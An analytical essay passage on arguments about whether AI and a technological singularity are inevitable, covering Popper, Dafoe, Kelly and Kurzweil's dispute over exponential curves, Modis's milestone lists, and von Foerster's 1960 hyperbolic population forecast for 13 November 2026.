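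The history of printing is a better test than Petrov's decision because it concerns a technology. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, and the method had much less effect there than in Europe. A defender of inevitability can answer that the difference was temporary, since both regions now use digital type, which handles Chinese characters easily. This is a fair reply about type, but digital type did not undo the effects of several centuries in which Europeans had cheaper printed books.

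The same defender can also concede that people control how a technology is used. On this view, full automation is coming, but societies can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them. This is a much weaker claim than saying the future is fixed, because two societies with the same machines could be very different places to live.

Drago thinks that choices made in the recent history of AI brought general AI decades closer. For example, Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although this was not the most profitable course. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return.

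Dafoe gives more weight to the falling cost of computing. Researchers had some of the basic ideas about training neural networks long before they had enough computing power to use them well. Once computing is so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment, somebody is likely to come up with the remaining ideas. A breakthrough is therefore impractical before a certain window of time and unlikely to stay undiscovered after it.

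Drago and Dafoe disagree about how wide that window is. The choices Drago describes affected when AI arrived, but don't show that different choices would have led to a lasting alternative. Still, if a few organisations could bring AI forward by decades, others could presumably have delayed it by decades.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Another objection is that nobody can know where history is heading, because nobody knows what people will discover. The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" for the view that social science can and should predict the course of history. *Historical Laws*, a critical review of the book, and an article in Mises Wire both set out the core of his argument:

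1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, partly because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, a physicist who could have written out the theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then.

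The standard reply is that broad trends may be predictable even when particular discoveries are not. In 1990, biologists starting to sequence the human genome could expect to finish in about fifteen years, although they did not know the sequence. Dafoe gives the example of Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, which let people predict chip density years in advance without knowing how engineers would achieve it.

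The third step therefore holds only for features of history that depend on which discoveries people make. Other features can be predictable even if the path to them isn't, just as the ball can settle at the bottom of the bowl whichever way it rolls.

This reply probably does not work for predictions of an intelligence explosion. In 1990, biologists already had a method of sequencing DNA and knew roughly how much there was to sequence. Nobody has a comparable list of what remains to be done to build superintelligent machines, or knows whether each improvement will make the next one easier or harder. Vinge thought the outcome was more certain than the process that would lead to it, but what researchers discover about that process may determine the outcome.

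Popper accepted predictions about what will happen in a society under certain conditions, but he warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Mises Wire mentions the defence that Karl Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. Anyone who predicts full automation could use the same defence, but only by giving up the claim that automation is inevitable.

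The Marxist writer George Novack holds in *Understanding History* that the purpose of social science, like that of natural science, is to foresee correctly in order to act effectively. This fits poorly with inevitability, because a government that foresees a famine can import grain and perhaps prevent it.

Even if Popper's argument succeeds, it shows only that the future of technology is unpredictable, and an unpredictable future could still be inevitable.

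### Whether humanity could become better at choosing

Humanity is not very good at acting as a single agent, but this may not be permanent. People have built larger and more deliberate forms of organisation over time. If that trend continues, a future civilisation might be able to decide which technologies to develop in a way that today's divided governments cannot. People who argue for inevitability leave out this possibility if they extrapolate the growth of technology but assume that institutions will stay as they are.

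The obvious objection is that learning to act together on such a scale might take centuries, while the machines in question might arrive within decades. People who call for better coordination also tend to be vague about what tools or institutions would produce it. And those who distrust extrapolations of technology can't simply assume that cooperation will keep growing as it has.

But the whole of humanity may not need to agree. Borretti points out that advancing the most capable AI systems costs hundreds of billions of dollars, that only the United States and China are competing, and that the few researchers who can do the work keep moving between the same companies. He counts only two companies at the frontier, which leaves out Google DeepMind, but even ten would be a small number to regulate. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which North Korea built despite its poverty.

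This advantage may not last. If the efficiency of AI algorithms keeps tripling every year, a system that costs $100 billion to train today would cost about $140 million in six years, and an agreement would have to cover many more groups. The agreement might slow that fall in cost by slowing research, but it probably could not stop it, because some of the necessary knowledge is already public.

Better coordination would also not guarantee that people refused the technology. A united humanity might decide to automate all work because most people wanted to. But that would be a choice, and the technology would not have come if people had chosen otherwise.

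### "Inevitable" by when

Borretti also objects that the word "inevitable" has no time limit. Humans may well not be the most intelligent beings in the universe a million years from now, but that does not imply anything about the next ten years, and it gives nobody a reason to build superintelligence today. He compares the inference to arguing that someone who will die someday might as well die now. He suggests "n-inevitable" for an outcome that is inevitable within n years, and denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

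A person can be almost certain that something will happen eventually and still think it unlikely in the next decade. If it has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it will have happened is about 10 per cent after ten years, 63 per cent after a hundred and 99 per cent after five hundred.

Even the claim that an outcome will happen eventually assumes that its yearly chance does not fall too quickly. If the chance is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that it ever happens does not exceed 2 per cent. A long enough future makes an outcome nearly certain only if something keeps the yearly chance high enough, so the claim still depends on the assumptions about motives, money and rivalry.

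A claim of inevitability needs a date by which the outcome will happen, as well as a date from which nobody could prevent it. Barnett and colleagues give no date by which full automation will happen, although they accept that bans could delay it. Their claim is therefore equally consistent with a delay of five years and one of five hundred.

### What could prove the claim wrong

Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim when they discuss counterexamples. They first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place. When they discuss technologies that societies have restricted, they claim only that nobody can prevent a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They say that nuclear power has good substitutes and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage.

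Drago argues that this makes the position unfalsifiable, because the judgement about a technology's importance depends only on whether anyone built it. On this view, a technology that people build must have offered a decisive advantage, and one they don't build can't have been important.

The complaint is partly unfair, because there is a reason to exempt cloning besides the fact that nobody has developed it. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, so any advantage would come slowly. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how large an advantage has to be, or how soon it has to come, before restraint becomes impossible. Without such a threshold, a believer in inevitability could dismiss any new counterexample by saying that its advantage was too small or too slow to arrive.

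A testable version of the claim would set the threshold in advance. For instance, it could be that if independent experts judge that a technology is feasible and would halve a major industry's costs within ten years of adoption, some country will adopt it within thirty years. The experts would have to publish their list before anyone knew which technologies had succeeded. If several technologies on the list went unused in every country, and the experts still thought they would have worked, the claim would be wrong.

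Such a test would show whether the general rule that Barnett and colleagues apply to full automation is true. It would not settle the case of full automation itself, which nobody has attempted and which may differ from anything on the list.

Borretti raises a related problem about trends. Someone who cites the past growth of intelligence as evidence that humanity is destined to build superintelligent machines could also cite it as evidence that people will instead enhance their own minds or copy them into computers. A trend that fits several incompatible futures can't show that any one of them is inevitable.

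### The determinism that survives

These objections don't rule out weaker kinds of technological determinism. Dafoe distinguishes several views that go by that name, and they differ on how much people can change.

| View | What it claims | Example | Could people change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build political aims into designs, which then shape behaviour | Straight boulevards in Paris that helped cavalry reach riots | Yes, by choosing another design |
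| Technological momentum | Past investment makes a system hard to abandon | American cities that depend on cars | Yes, but at a rising cost |
| Unintended consequences | Effects that nobody foresaw push society around | Langdon Winner's image of a "sea of unintended consequences" | Partly, once they see the effects |
| Autonomous technology | Technology drives history and people serve it | "The Machine" in the work of Lewis Mumford | Hardly at all |
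| Selection by competition | Groups that refuse a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it | Japan after 1853 | Yes, if they can limit the competition |

The idea of autonomous technology would best support inevitability, but it lacks a mechanism. Later historians and sociologists who looked closely at how inventions developed found people with competing ideas and interests, and no separate force called technology. Dafoe thinks they were right about the details but too quick to dismiss patterns that appear only on a larger scale. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and falling stones make waves, but reject the claim that the Moon raises the tides because nobody has yet explained how it could.

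Dafoe's own explanation of the large patterns is military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals do. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the useful technology spreads even if most people would have preferred to do without it. Societies can see the danger coming and change before they are defeated.

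Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers had kept the country largely closed to foreigners for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade. Within about fifteen years, Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that Japan could stay closed for so long because it was an island and hard to invade. Geography therefore affected how soon competition limited Japan's choice.

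Dafoe also uses an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long had many small, local power stations, which suited its preference for local control, but they became too expensive and a national grid replaced them. Parliament approved the grid in 1926 and much of it was working by the mid-1930s, although Dafoe places the change in the Second World War. The earlier dates make the case better evidence of economic than of military pressure.

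The objections about hidden assumptions don't apply to this kind of determinism, because it is explicit about what the process depends on. It explains why a company or country that refuses a technology on its own may achieve little. It also implies that the pressure weakens when rivals can reach an agreement or no longer threaten one another. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences governments.

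Selection also doesn't always favour the most powerful technology. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still collapse if it destroys the surroundings it depends on. If Borretti is right that superintelligent machines would destroy the people who built them, competition could push a country to build them even though it would not survive to benefit.

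## Whether the singularity is in the data or in where the observer stands

Competition may explain why technology keeps advancing, but it doesn't predict when a singularity would occur. Dates such as 2029 and 2045 come from extrapolating curves, and whoever draws a curve does so from some point along it. Kevin Kelly believes inventions come in a largely fixed order, but he thinks the singularity is an illusion created by the observer's position. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay from his online book in progress, The Technium, he argued that anyone who looks back along an exponential curve sees it take off at about the present, whenever that is.

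### Kelly's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

Kelly's main example is "Countdown to Singularity", Kurzweil's chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The line on the chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly wrote. Kevin Drum, a journalist at the Washington Monthly, continued it to the present, and the singularity then seemed to be happening already. Kelly concluded that the chart would have looked the same at almost any date. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have found the singularity arriving in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for anyone alive ten years later.)

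Philip Winston made the same point with redrawn growth curves, which Kelly added to the essay. In the first picture, the curve becomes almost vertical thirty years ahead. The next picture covers ten more years on a taller scale. The part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the right-hand edge. For example, if the quantity doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, so the old peak reaches only 3 per cent of the height of the new chart. The last picture uses a logarithmic vertical scale, on which the curve becomes a straight line and no point stands out.

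Kelly also thought that people living through a great transition can't perceive it. His example was the first people to speak a language, who would not have noticed that anything had begun. And he doubted that a mind able to imagine a better mind can necessarily build one.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere along the curve, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He used "singularity" to compare the future to the event horizon of a black hole, rather than to mean a point of infinite growth. The horizon is hard to see past from outside, although nothing there is infinite.

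Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension of the chart as "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended into the future only when the time axis is linear, and even then somebody has to check that new technologies will be available to keep the growth going. The milestone chart's time axis is logarithmic. He said the chart's only purpose was to show that evolution and technology had accelerated.

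His main reply was that the same smooth growth has very different effects at different levels. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looked identical on a logarithmic scale, but this time the growth changed how people lived.

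Kurzweil also responded to doubts that people can build better minds. He wrote that chimpanzees can't because they lack what it takes to create technology, including a thumb that can handle objects easily, whereas people had already simulated some regions of the brain. He expected that within about twenty years people would work out how all of the brain's several hundred regions operate.

He was right about Drum's extension. Equal steps along the chart's time axis go from 100 years ago to 10 years, one year and five weeks, and never reach the present, so extending the line only adds events to the recent past. If each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and the present, extending the line would require milestones a year ago, six months ago and three months ago, each as important as the invention of writing, and nobody has noticed any. But this also means that Kurzweil's chart,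 despite its title, can't count down to anything in the future.

His remedy of using a linear time axis doesn't work for the milestone data. Because the data follow a hyperbola, the gaps would form a curve that falls more and more steeply on those axes, so extending it as a straight line would be wrong.

### Why the bend is always recent

Kelly's central point holds for every exponential, and the proof is short. Let D be the doubling time. The size of the quantity s years before an observer's present is

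x(now − s) = x(now) × 2^(−s/D)

As a share of its present size, the quantity was therefore 2^(−s/D), which depends on how far back the observer looks but not on the year in which she looks. Suppose that the curve seems to bend where it reaches a tenth of its present height. Setting 2^(−s/D) equal to 1/10 gives

s = D × log₂10 ≈ 3.3 × D

So the bend is always 3.3 doubling times in the past. The table shows this for a quantity that doubles every ten years.

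| Observer's present | Size (1900 = 1) | Year when the size was a tenth of that | Years since the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 1867 | 33 |
| 1950 | 32 | 1917 | 33 |
| 2000 | 1,024 | 1967 | 33 |
| 2050 | 32,768 | 2017 | 33 |

Defining the bend differently changes how far back it lies, but that distance still stays constant as time passes. For example, if the bend is where the curve reaches a hundredth of its present height, it is always 6.6 doubling times ago.

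Kelly exaggerates when he writes that the slope at the right-hand edge is infinite. On a square chart covering ten doublings, the curve ends at an angle of about 82 degrees, and on one covering fifty it ends at about 88 degrees. On a chart with a longer history, the bend therefore looks sharper and closer to the edge, although the growth is no faster.

Kurzweil's 2005 book describes growth as turning explosive after the "knee" of the curve. In reply, Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Observers therefore can't tell from the shape of an exponential curve that their own time is special. This applies to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which he bases on exponential growth in computing.

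### Levels that do not move with the observer

The proof concerns sizes measured against the present, but a fixed level is different. If a quantity has size x0 in year t0, it reaches level L in the year

t0 + D × log₂(L/x0)

This formula does not refer to an observer. The quantity in the table reaches 1,024 in the year 2000, which is 100 years away for someone in 1900, 50 years away for someone in 1950, and 50 years in the past for someone in 2050. If something important happens at that level, an observer who calls it near is right in 1999 but wrong in 1900.

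Kurzweil's example of the Arpanet is sound for this reason. The creation of a machine that matches human researchers at designing machines would also be a real event, with a particular date if it happened at all. The argument about self-improving machines starts from that event.

It is hard to know which level of computing power matters. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil estimates that simulating a human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If computing power doubles every year, it crosses that hundredfold range in less than seven years. The greater uncertainty is whether enough calculations, with the right software, would produce a machine that can do research, and growth in computing power can't settle that. Kurzweil also puts the Singularity at a much higher level than one human brain, so someone who accepted his curve could choose a different level and get a different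 date.

Forecasters may be tempted to choose a level they will live to see. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* distrusts anyone who predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in his own lifetime, and asks why the predicted year is never 2525 or 7510. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963 and has suggested a convergence around 2040, admitted in 2006 that he probably would not live long past 2040 and might be finding the patterns he wanted.

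This is a reason to check such forecasts carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Some generation has to be alive when any event happens, and people who predicted in 1961 that they would live to see a Moon landing were right. The suspicion also applies to critics of the singularity. Modis (2002) concluded in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the pace of change was peaking around 1990, and that people born in the mid-1940s were living through the most eventful 80 years in the history of the universe.

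Some twenty years after the exchange with Kurzweil, Kelly reissued his essay in his newsletter. One reader objected that a phase transition is not about the rate of change, because the underlying quantity can change smoothly while the rules of the system change abruptly. For example, a pile of uranium can grow at a steady rate and do very little until it reaches a critical size, when it begins to sustain a chain reaction. Kelly agreed. He wrote that he had confused this older idea of a singularity with the intelligence explosion that might lead to one, and that a phase transition could come "any day now".

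That is a large concession, and it leaves his argument about exponential curves intact. A smooth curve neither shows whether a transition is near nor rules one out. His claim that people can't perceive a transition from within is weaker. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that people recognised the importance of nuclear energy long before anyone produced it, and the importance of the internet while it was spreading.

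### Why milestone charts come out straight

Another reader of the reissued essay liked its argument but wrote that Kurzweil's countdown chart still made technology feel inevitable, because its line is so "unyielding". Much of the line's regularity comes from measuring time back from the present.

The chart measures time back from a reference point, and every event on it happened by that date. The gap between one event and the next therefore can't be longer than the time between the first event and the reference point. An event 50 years before the reference point can't be followed by a gap of more than 50 years, however slowly history is moving. So the gaps have to become short towards the right-hand end of the chart.

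Gaps in the distant past, by contrast, don't have to be long. A list could include a thousand events from the age of the dinosaurs, spaced a hundred thousand years apart. But a compiler who wants about thirty events for the whole history of the universe will leave nearly all of them out. The limit on recent gaps and the omission of most distant events together push the points towards a falling line.

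The line depends on the reference point. Suppose four events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before 2000. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. Each gap is half the time from the earlier event to 2000, so plotting the gaps against time before 2000 gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If time is measured from 1875 instead, the same events are 875, 375, 125 and 0 years in the past, and the gaps are 57, 67 and 100 per cent of the time from the earlier event to 1875. The line bends, and the last event can't be plotted because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

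The same thing happens with the real list. The table uses four consecutive milestones from the version that Modis published in 2012.

| Milestone | Years to next milestone | Gap as a share of time before 2000 | Gap as a share of time before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, the wheel, early empires | 2,470 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 997 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
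| Printing press, scientific method | 316 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Moving the reference point by 200 years barely affects the older milestones but greatly affects the recent ones. Kelly was therefore wrong to say that Franklin would have seen the singularity in 1800 if he had drawn "the same graph". With Modis's list, Franklin would have seen a line bend as it approached his own time.

Franklin would have needed his own list, and a plausible one is easy to write. It might include Gutenberg's printing press (about 1450), Galileo's telescope (1609), Newcomen's steam engine (1712), the American Declaration of Independence (1776) and the French Revolution (1789). Measured as a share of the time left between the earlier event and 1800, the gaps are 45, 54, 73 and 54 per cent, about as regular as those on Modis's list. Someone in 1800 could have taken them as evidence that history was accelerating towards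 a climax in his own lifetime.

On Modis's list, the steam engine and both revolutions are a single milestone, which he dates to 223 years before 2000. An observer in 1800 would have seen them as three separate events, two of them very recent. So Kelly's claim can still hold in a different form: the chart would look similar at many dates if people at each date chose the events.

### How Modis made his list

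Modis began with twenty milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. Critics said the choice might be biased, so he collected lists from other people, as his 2002 paper describes. He ended up with thirteen lists and 302 dates. To combine them, he sorted the dates into intervals that grow longer further back in time, choosing the intervals so that each contained one cluster. Each cluster became one of the "canonical" milestones that Kurzweil later used.

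Modis says that the clusters made this choice of intervals obvious, but the method tends to produce a straight line. If the intervals lengthen in proportion to their distance from the present, and each yields one milestone, the milestones will be spaced in roughly the same way even if the original dates are not. This can't fully explain the trend, because Kurzweil's chart of the separate lists also shows it, with more scatter. But it does make the smoothness of the canonical list poor evidence for a law.

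The format of a list can also influence which events go on it. Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" squeezes the history of the universe into one year. Modis noticed that in places Sagan seems to pick one event for each unit of the calendar. The dates support Modis. Fifteen consecutive entries, from the first worms to early primates, are on average about 41 million years apart, which is the length of one day on the calendar. The last eleven are about 480 years apart, close to the 475 years that one second represents.

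Within a single field, the acceleration can disappear. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list that Modis used has nine events between the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, and the extinction of the dinosaurs. The gaps between them, in millions of years, are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74. The gaps don't get shorter over time, and the last is the longest. The strong acceleration appears when someone joins a biologist's list, with tens of millions of years between events, to a historian's list, with hundreds of years between events. Joining them requires assuming that the events are comparable, and Modis explicitly assumed that all his milestones were equally important. It is hard to say what would make the printing press as important as the first flowering plants.

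The most recent entries on the list depend on even fewer people. Of the twelve lists that Modis found, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis wrote a thirteenth partly to fill that gap. Any date for the singularity calculated from the canonical list therefore depends heavily on what Modis, a physicist, thought important in about 2000.

Kurzweil presented the evidence as coming from fifteen independent lists. Modis objected that all of them came from Modis's own two articles, that two were not independent, and that Kurzweil had counted the average of thirteen lists as another source. One of the others was a biology professor's homework assignment that was no longer online.

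### Whether people remember the past in this pattern

Schmidhuber (2012) describes a similar pattern in history, in which the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years have shrunk exponentially and seem to converge on zero within a few decades. But he asks whether this is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

He first suggested in 2006 that people and their history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they recede, so that the time between two and four lifetimes ago gets as much attention as the time between four and eight. Suppose that something important happened every ten years for the past 10,000 years. A historian who remembers one event from each doubling of distance (10 to 20 years ago, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on) will list about ten of the thousand events. On her list, history accelerates towards the present,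 although the events actually came at a steady rate.

Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who did the same. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus arrived in America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If each interval is half as long as the last, the sequence converges in 1540.

Modis came to have a similar suspicion about his own data. Somebody told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He wrote that the fading of distant events from memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern of his milestones.

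This is a problem for Korotayev's argument as well as Kurzweil's. Korotayev was impressed that Modis and Panov, who worked from different sources, produced lists with singular dates only two years apart. Using different sources protects well against one person's prejudices, but both men wrote their lists within a few years of 2000, so a bias towards recent events would have affected both lists in the same way. Adding more lists by people alive today would not remove that bias.

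People who use another test of importance can also find that change has slowed. IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* measures innovation by its effect on people's lives. The author's grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electricity, telephones, radio, television, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. The article treats her lifetime as evidence against the idea that innovation affects people more and more. This list is also one person's selection, and it mostly shows how much the result depends on the question the compiler asks.

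Memory is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. The Earth really did have no life larger than microbes for more than two billion years. Some of the evidence also comes from population figures, which don't depend on which events someone chooses. Modis gives world population as about 150 million at the time of Christ, 700 million in the middle of the seventeenth century, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. The average doubling time fell from about 740 years to 260 and then to 94. The early figures are rough estimates, but no plausible error would remove the trend. Human history has probably accelerated, but the milestone lists are a poor way to measure by how much or towards what date.

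### A singular date that stays where it is

Kelly treats all accelerating growth as exponential, and his criticism fails for hyperbolic growth. An exponential becomes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but Kelly says this happens when both axes are. Both axes of Kurzweil's chart are logarithmic, so, as Korotayev pointed out, its straight line indicates a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a specific date.

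That date doesn't depend on the observer. If growth follows N = C/(T − t), the curve was at a tenth of its present height when ten times as many years remained before T. If T is 2029, that point is 1,800 years in the past for an observer in 1829, 900 years for one in 1929, and 90 years for one in 2019. Because the bend in the curve gets closer as T approaches, the observers can tell that they are at different points on the curve, and the one in 1829 can tell that the singularity is still far off.

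One can find out which kind of growth has occurred by fitting a singular date to the data available in some earlier year, repeating this for later years, and seeing whether the date moves. When N = C/(T − t), the last doubling took as long as the time remaining until T, so a simple estimate of the singular date is the last year of data plus the length of the last doubling. The table applies this rule to two imaginary data sets.

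| Last year of data | Estimate if growth is exponential, doubling every 30 years | Estimate if growth is hyperbolic with T = 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1829 | 1859 | 2029 |
| 1929 | 1959 | 2029 |
| 1979 | 2009 | 2029 |
| 2009 | 2039 | 2029 |

The supposed singularity is always thirty years away on the exponential, as Kelly would predict, but stays in 2029 on the hyperbola. Real data contain errors, so even the hyperbola's estimate will move a little. A 10 per cent error in the last doubling time shifts the estimated date by about 20 years if the estimate is made in 1829, but by only 2 years if it is made in 2009. Estimates of a real singular date should therefore vary within a narrowing range, rather than move steadily later as they do for a false one. World population stayed close to a single hyperbola until about 1970 and then diverged from it.

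A blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), shows how easily a fit can produce a date without this test. Its author, who calls the exercise "unhinged", fitted hyperbolas to five measures of progress in AI: scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For four of them, the fit kept improving as the singular date moved further away, so the best date was the latest one the program was allowed to try. The code measure had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this kind can always fit perfectly.

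Only the count of papers gave a date of its own, a Tuesday in 2034. After publication, a reader found mistakes in three of the test scores. The author corrected them, but the date did not change because the scores had never affected it. The post concludes, half seriously, that people's excitement is heading for a singularity while the machines improve at a constant rate.

That conclusion is doubtful, even as a joke with a point. The author took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential improvement. The post's formula would also give a finite date for a count of papers that was growing exponentially, because it can fit any curve that rises faster and faster. The post did not repeat the fit without the last year or two of papers. If doing so moved the date from 2034 to 2032 or 2033, the number of papers would be growing exponentially,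 and the predicted date would keep moving later as new papers were added.

To apply the test to milestone lists, researchers would have to use lists written in earlier centuries, such as the chapter headings of old universal histories. Removing the recent events from a modern list would not be enough, because whoever compiled it chose the older events from a modern point of view too. In the example of events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before 2000, the gaps point to 2000 even though the last event happened in 1875. If lists from 1700, 1800 and 1900 all pointed to the same date in the twenty-first century, that would be strong evidence for a real singular date. If each pointed to a time soon after its own publication, the pattern would come from how historians choose events.

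Another test is whether predicted milestones occur. Modis extended the accelerating trend in his milestones and got new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. His *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* gives the first three dates as 2008, 2015 and 2018 and reports that no such milestones appeared. Korotayev does not take his equation for the same list literally, but if one does, its singular date of 2029 implies about four milestones between 2000 and 2025.

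Modis counts one new milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) uses a new list of fourteen milestones since the domestication of fire, with AI as the latest, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. A believer in acceleration could easily reach four by adding smartphones, gene editing and mRNA vaccines. Nobody could find a milestone every six days, so the steepest version of the trend has failed. Whether the gentler versions have failed still depends on who chooses the milestones.

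A measured quantity such as population or economic output avoids this problem, because measuring it doesn't require deciding which events were important. If its singular date stayed the same through a century of wars, new laws and changes of government, that would be some evidence that political choices had little effect on the trend. Such choices might still affect it later by changing the conditions that sustained the growth.

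## Whether a law of growth outlasts the conditions that produced it

World population is a measured quantity of this kind, and three scientists once fitted a hyperbola to it that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The forecast is a good test of extrapolating a long trend because it had two thousand years of data, a close fit and a plausible cause.

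### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual model of animal populations, in which the growth rate falls as numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until crowding and competition for food stop them. *Doomsday* argues that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and produces more, so the growth rate rises with the number of people.

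To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the hyperbola that fitted them best. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the general growth equation used earlier, this corresponds to b = 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The typical gap between the equation and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

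The equation also did well on the cut-off test. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted the singular date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink as the date approaches, as they should if the growth is hyperbolic.

The exact day was partly a joke. The fraction 0.87 of a year is about 317 days, which gives 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The paper also runs the equation backwards, which gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the date and used it to draw attention to accelerating growth.

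He and his co-authors were serious about both the equation and the warning. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the three defended their mathematics at length.

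### Right for thirty years

The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions. The last column gives the growth rate the equation implies, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Equation | Actual population | Equation's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
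| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% a year |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the singular date were five and a half years later, the formula would still give about 33 billion people for November 2026. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual population, a month before the date, at around 8.3 billion.

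But the forecast took a long time to fail. The equation beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only from about 1993, as the historian Alan MacEachern recounts in an article adapted by SciTechDaily (2026). In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. The demographer Harold Dorn had written in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly a prediction proved unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

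This success was partly luck. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the equation implied only 1.7 per cent, so the population pulled ahead of the curve. Growth then slowed, while the equation's rate kept rising and had passed the 1968 peak by 1980. Because of its earlier lead, the population did not fall below the curve until about 1993.

People who date the end of the hyperbola to the 1960s, the early 1970s or 1993 are measuring different things. The growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, but the total stayed close to the curve for another quarter of a century. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the law still held long after its cause had weakened. A technological trend could likewise continue for years because of earlier investment, even after its cause had weakened.

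### How people built the peoplo-stat

Hyperbolic population growth depended on better living conditions leading to more people, and for a long time they did. Most of the later acceleration came from more children surviving rather than from larger families. Sanitation, better food and the germ theory of disease reduced early deaths. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that von Foerster and his co-authors had misunderstood where population growth came from. Death rates can only fall so far, so this source of acceleration runs out once most children survive.

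Meanwhile, richer and better educated people had fewer children. Women gained access to education, paid work and contraception, and families moved to cities, where children cost more and contribute less work than on a farm. More output therefore no longer meant more people. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors had asked for.

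They expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult, and suggested laws and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. China and India did use coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says people evidently already had the peoplo-stat built in, since surveys almost everywhere find they want about two children.

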